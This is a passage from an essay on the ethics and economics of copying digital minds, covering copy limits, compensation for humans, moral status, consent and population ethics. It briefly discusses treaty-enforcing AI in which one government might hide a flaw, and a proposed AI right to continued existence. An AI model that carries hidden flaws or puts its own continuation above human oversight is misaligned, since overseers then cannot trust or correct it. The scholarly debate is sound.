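Hanson also mentions holding all copies of a mind legally responsible for what any one of them does, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. A family of a million copies would then have good reason to watch its members. He thinks some families might decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep prices high enough to recover the cost of training. A government could more easily enforce a limit on a family organised like this than on a million independent minds.

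Even so, some minds might not care about punishment. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people could create groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and that threats against individual minds wouldn't deter them. Legal penalties would have to target the goal itself or whoever created the minds.

### Countries that allow more copying

A government that limits copying has to consider what other governments will do. Hanson told io9 that if most countries were cautious about the first emulations, the new economy would grow in the few that weren't, and those countries would soon dominate the world. A minimum wage would put a country at a similar disadvantage. He thinks rules that help a country compete are the most likely to survive.

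Hanson also argues that a ban on uploading would make the eventual change worse. Computers would keep improving during the ban, so when some country allowed uploading, the first few minds could run faster and copy themselves more cheaply. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. The change would also be more sudden, with a greater risk of war.

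Bostrom draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of competition. He considers minds that keep some room for friendship, art and play, and so lose ground to minds devoted entirely to growth. A country could protect the first kind with taxes and subsidies, he says, but countries that didn't would grow faster. In the long run, the country with the protections would become insignificant or abandon them. With fast copying, this might happen quite soon, and a government that foresaw it might abandon the protections even earlier.

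He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could keep control. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody enforced. Because it would have no competitors, it could adopt policies that slowed growth somewhat.

Bostrom makes one exception, for policies that maximise a country's total productivity, and it is important for copying because countries compete. A country that caps copies at 100,000 to raise their wages has a surplus of 216, while a rival without a cap has 250 and can invest the extra 34 every year to pull ahead. But a country that pays each copy 0.0005 and stops at 250,000 copies has the full 250. If its rival paid every new copy as well, the rival would have a million copies and no surplus, and would fall behind because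 it failed to limit claims on its fund.

Compensation is more vulnerable to competition between countries. A country that pays its humans 100 a year has 150 left to invest or spend on weapons, while a rival that pays nobody has 250. Bostrom's argument applies to this difference whether or not either country limits copying. The difference is most worrying where resources have no owner yet. Bostrom and Shulman note that almost all future resources lie in outer space, and that a society with access to them could quickly grow far larger than the others and then easily coerce them. They want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty.

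Payments might also attract copies from abroad, since a mind can travel over a network. A country could admit them as workers without letting them claim from the fund, as some countries now do with recent immigrants. It could do this alone, but it would need other countries' agreement to raise copies' wages, because foreign copies could sell the same work remotely for less.

Countries that wanted a common limit could use AI to enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", minds that two governments build to carry out an agreement neither trusts the other to keep. To prevent either side from hiding a flaw, the governments could design the bot together, or the less skilled side could build it and the more skilled side inspect it. Joint design fails if one side can't detect the other's tricks, and the second method fails if the less skilled side can't build a good enough mind. Governments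 would first have to agree on how many copies to allow and who gets the permits, which may be harder than enforcing the limit.

A singleton would be a dangerous way to solve these problems. Bostrom warns that it could increase the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. A country doesn't need a singleton to stop new copies from draining its compensation fund, because it can decide for itself whom the fund pays.

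## Would it be fair to favour humans over poor copies?

Hanson's 1994 proposal would tax copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Hanson acknowledges that, counted per copy, this is "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich". In the model with one unit of land, a tax of 0.00058 a year on each copy stops copying at 100,000 copies and leaves each one 0.001, just enough to run on. Each of the thousand humans gets 0.058 from the tax and another 0.158 in rent as a landowner, for a total income 216 times a copy's.

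Humans also cost more to keep alive than copies. Each human needs 0.1 a year. The landowner has about twice that, while the copy has exactly what it needs. A human without land would have only the 0.058, which is 58 times a copy's income but too little to live on. Taxing copies to help her would move money from minds that can still get by to someone who can't. The footnote's objection is much stronger against paying the landowner than against paying a human without land.

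The tax might not make any copy poorer. Each copy would live on 0.001 with or without it, but there would be 100,000 copies with the tax and 250,000 without it. If the tax is in place before the copying starts, the losers are the landowners, whose rent falls, and perhaps the 150,000 copies that are never made. Much of the dispute about fairness depends on whether someone who never exists can lose anything.

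### The case for putting copies first

One argument for the copies is that they may matter as much as humans and could greatly outnumber them. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) set out two premises supporting this: any being that can deliberate consciously as well as a human deserves at least equal rights, and AI systems will soon be able to do so. Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism accept the moral premise. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether readers should accept the conclusion or reject a premise, but they find it suspiciously self-serving to rank humans above all other animals while denying that any machine could rank above humans.

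Resources may also go further when spent on copies, since each copy needs only a hundredth as much as a human in the land model. But this advantage could take time to appear. *Futures with Digital Minds* assumes that digital minds will at first need as much energy as humans to produce the same amount of consciousness. It also notes that faster-thinking minds might not have more well-being per year if well-being depends on calendar time.

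Some copies would have very short lives. A mind that could live for centuries but runs out of money after a week loses a great deal, and Shulman and Bostrom think this loss could give it an especially strong claim to help. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes giving AI persons a basic right to continue existing, which might include access to energy. Governments could override the right only for a compelling reason, such as human safety. Keeping a landless human alive might be a compelling enough reason, but doubling a comfortable landowner's income probably wouldn't be.

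However, the argument that copies should get money because they are poor works only if a limited number of copies can claim it. If new copies can claim it too, as with a basic income open to them, the money pays for more lives at the same standard of living, and the argument has to be that more lives are better.

### What equal moral status requires

Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles for judging whether unequal treatment is unfair. Both apply to beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on brain cells and the other on chips. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, they have the same moral status even if they came into existence differently, for example if one was born and the other was copied.

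Suppose a surgeon works alongside an emulation of herself. The hospital would violate the substrate principle if it ignored the emulation's distress because the emulation runs on chips. It would violate the ontogeny principle if it protected the emulation but ignored that emulation's copies because they were copies.

Equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a doctor who treats a younger patient before an older one because the younger patient will benefit more. People may also have special duties to their families or to people they have made promises to. The law could set different rules on reproduction for digital minds because they are much easier to copy.

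Bostrom and Shulman add that the principles may need to be narrower to fit a politically feasible and broadly acceptable social order. This exception is risky because a majority that wanted to exploit digital minds could always say that treating them equally was politically impossible.

Paying the former owners of a dam is consistent with both principles, as long as an emulation who owned a share gets paid too. It is harder to justify compensating only humans for lost wages. A digital lawyer can also lose her wages to copies of a better lawyer, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that obsolete digital minds may be unable to live on what machines earn. A government that compensated human lawyers but not her would need a better reason than her being digital.

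### Reasons to pay humans first

The most familiar reason to favour humans is ownership. Shulman and Bostrom note that many moral theories treat giving away one's own property as generous but optional, and giving away other people's as wrong. This supports the landowner's claim to her rent, but not any claim by a human without land. A copy comes into existence when all the land already has owners, as does a child born into a poor family. Most people think such a child has some claim on the rich, though not on everything they own.

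A promise could give humans a claim that doesn't depend on owning land. Suppose an emulation is allowed to use a dam and agrees in return that she and her copies will pay humans from the dam's income. Every copy will remember agreeing to this. Bostrom and Shulman compare related copies to a person's earlier and later selves, and think they might share responsibilities as well as rights. If so, the promise could bind the copies more firmly than a parent's promise binds a child.

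A newly designed mind would have no such memory, but its designers could make it want to respect human property. Shulman and Bostrom think this might be less objectionable than engineering a child's wishes, because a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences anyway. They also think designers might be able to avoid leaving the mind with hidden desires that conflict with the ones they gave it.

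Humans might instead justify favouring one another by their special ties. Governments already help their own poor before poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble racial supremacy. Someone might also have closer ties to a digital colleague than to a human stranger on the other side of the world. If humans may favour their own kind, so may copies, which outnumber humans 250 to one in the land model.

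These ties might justify favouring humans only for a while. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who thinks humanity has a right and even a duty to look after itself, to some extent, while it is still developing. Sebo thinks humans might have a duty to devote most of their resources to nonhumans once they can do so sustainably.

Shulman and Bostrom also offer a more modest defence of human privileges, noting that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

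### How much would the compromise cost?

In Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, humans keep 0.01 percent of resources and the rest goes to "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might also like it almost as much as having everything, so people who are unsure which moral theory is right have good reason to choose it.

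This works only if total output is enormous. In the land model, 0.01 percent of the output of 500 is 0.05, or half of what one human needs. Output would have to be 2,000 times larger for that share to cover the 100 that all thousand humans need.

In the meantime, paying humans could mean many fewer digital lives. The land could support a million copies if all the output went to running them, but about 787,000 if humans took 100 units of it first. A total utilitarian who thought the copies' lives were good would see having 213,000 fewer of them as a serious loss.

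Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the conflict might ease later. Total utilitarians don't care where or when good lives happen, so most of their share could be in distant galaxies in the far future, leaving humans more of what is nearby. But this doesn't help while humans and copies depend on the same planet's land and energy.

Shiller describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical, so agreeing now, before the copying, to reserve a share for humans would require shutting down few of them, if any. But even a fair agreement could be wrong to enforce later. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would enforce the same arrangement against humans in similar circumstances. People do have to honour property rights and public debts that are older than they are, but few would defend collecting such a debt if doing so would kill the debtor.

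A larger human share would be safer for humans but would leave less for everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman think there is a plausible case for existing humanity to control a significant fraction of all accessible resources, such as 10 percent, which is a thousand times the share in the compromise.

### Copying limits and reproductive liberty

Most people think the state shouldn't decide how many children someone can have. If the law lets a human have a third child but stops her digital neighbour from making a single copy, the neighbour can reasonably complain of discrimination.

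Shulman and Bostrom reply that humans would accept limits on themselves if they could have a baby every few minutes or make unlimited duplicates. Because the speed of copying would be the reason for the limit, it would also have to apply to an uploaded human. They compare it to campaign finance laws, which can restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations because of their much greater power to influence elections.

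Humans would probably accept such limits, but that doesn't prove the limits are fair. The argument for them is most convincing when copying would use up other people's money. A right to have children without interference doesn't include a right to make strangers pay for them. Refusing benefits to new copies, or requiring a bond in advance, still lets a mind make as many copies as it can support. A cap on copies that support themselves is harder to justify, because its main benefit is higher pay for the copies that already exist.

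A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, whom another reader calls Robin, makes a similar objection. He says universal abundance requires strict limits on population growth, so it really means "abundance for the already existing" and the worst possible poverty for everyone who never gets to exist.

Other readers of *Superintelligence 18* propose treating each family of copies as one citizen, with a fixed share of votes and basic income. One of them asks what would happen to a copy who had become a very different person and wanted to leave the family. If she could take her own vote and income with her, people would have a reason to make copies again. The proposed solution is a yearly quota for departures, based on economic growth. Until her turn came, she would depend on relatives who might shut her down if the family ran short of money.

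Families could also change their numbers to suit the rules. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel discusses "fission-fusion monsters", AI persons who can divide and merge at will. If a government paid each person equally, such a mind could split into ten just before the payment and merge again afterwards. This makes equal treatment per person hard to define.

### Are subsistence lives worth living?

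A copying limit prevents something valuable only if the copies would have had good lives. Hanson thinks poor lives can be well worth living. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compares people who reject a future of emulations to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. He advises them to find out what emulations would enjoy and take pride in before deciding, but he doesn't claim that everyone who still rejects that future is wrong.

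The commenter addressed as Robin argues that a low wage is nothing like slavery, since most humans who ever lived were poor but didn't live like slaves. He also expects emulations to have luxurious surroundings. Another reader replies that a mind that cares about its surroundings might lose out to one that cares only about its job.

Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports survey evidence that people living in poverty don't share the romantic view some others have of life on very little. But people can be unhappy with poverty and still have lives worth living, and much human poverty involves hunger and illness that an emulation could avoid.

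Bostrom is less confident than Hanson that emulations would be happy working all the time. According to *Superintelligence 18*, he considers how humans feel about work now, whether selection would favour people who enjoy it, and whether happiness makes people work harder. If unhappy minds were more productive, competition could fill the economy with them.

### Consent and control

Copies might say they were glad to exist, but this would be weak evidence if somebody had selected them for saying so. Suppose employers scan 10,000 people and only five agree to let their copies work for a bare living. If copies of those five fill every job and still agree, a survey will find that every worker approves, even though 99.95 percent of the people scanned refused.

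The five might enjoy the work, in which case their approval would be good evidence about their own lives. But one reader of *Superintelligence 18* points out that some people would agree to copying with almost no guarantees because they don't identify with their copies, so they would be consenting to a hard life for somebody else.

Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is enough to protect digital minds, even those as intelligent as a human adult, because designers could engineer minds to consent, or one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They recommend creating minds that are likely to approve of their own existence, and avoiding any that are likely to be miserable, even if they would approve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI developers may be tempted to shape what their systems say and want to play down questions about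 moral status.

Hanson has since argued that keeping digital minds servile and their culture close to ours would look a lot like slavery. Humans teach their children but let them change the culture when they grow up, and he thinks digital descendants should have similar freedom. He also welcomes Malthusian competition among them, because he believes human culture is drifting towards habits that can't last, such as very low birth rates, and that selection would correct this. Bostrom and Shulman are more doubtful about unregulated evolution, which they say would replace the values of existing governments and voters with whatever reproduces best in the very short run.

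The accusation of slavery fits some kinds of control much better than others. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad describe a hypothetical AI called Emma, whose mind is much like a human adult's. She can't vote, own property or choose to sign a contract. Her maker promotes her well-being when doing so is profitable, and doesn't let her develop political views in case they anger users.

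A human landlord who collects rent from a free copy does none of these things. A law against copies owning land denies them one of the freedoms that Emma lacks, and designing minds to want only to serve humans would be more troubling. In the land model, humans can receive full compensation without owning the copies or controlling what they think.

### Do additional lives count as a gain?

Suppose the government again shares all the rent among the copies, including new ones, so that a million copies live on 0.001 each instead of 250,000. The thousand humans get nothing and, if they have no other income, can't survive. The 750,000 extra copies make this better or worse depending on one's view of population ethics:

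| View | If copies' lives are good | If copies' lives are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Total view: maximise the sum of well-being | Better, if a year of a copy's life is worth more than 1/750 of a human year | Worse |
| Strict person-affecting view: consider only people who already exist | Worse, because humans lose and no existing copy gains | Worse, for the same reason |
| Asymmetric view: avoid creating bad lives, with no duty to create good ones | Worse, because the extra lives don't make up for the humans' loss | Much worse |

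Even on the total view, the largest population isn't always best. If the government shared the rent of 250 among only the first 250,000 copies, each would have an income of 0.002. This would be better than a million copies with 0.001 each if doubling a copy's income made its life more than four times as good. Sharing the rent this way could also be better on the person-affecting view, since 250,000 existing minds would gain and a thousand would lose.

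Few people accept the strict person-affecting view. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight. If they counted ten times as much as additional people, a year of a copy's life would have to be worth more than 1/75 of a human year to justify the humans' loss.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues that if future beings would have stronger claims than humans and be entitled to most of what humans have, that can be a reason not to create them. People who think a future full of good digital lives would be immensely valuable would regard not creating them as a terrible waste. Shulman and Bostrom think somebody unsure about population ethics should probably set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if they suspect that using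 everything for super-beneficiaries would be better.
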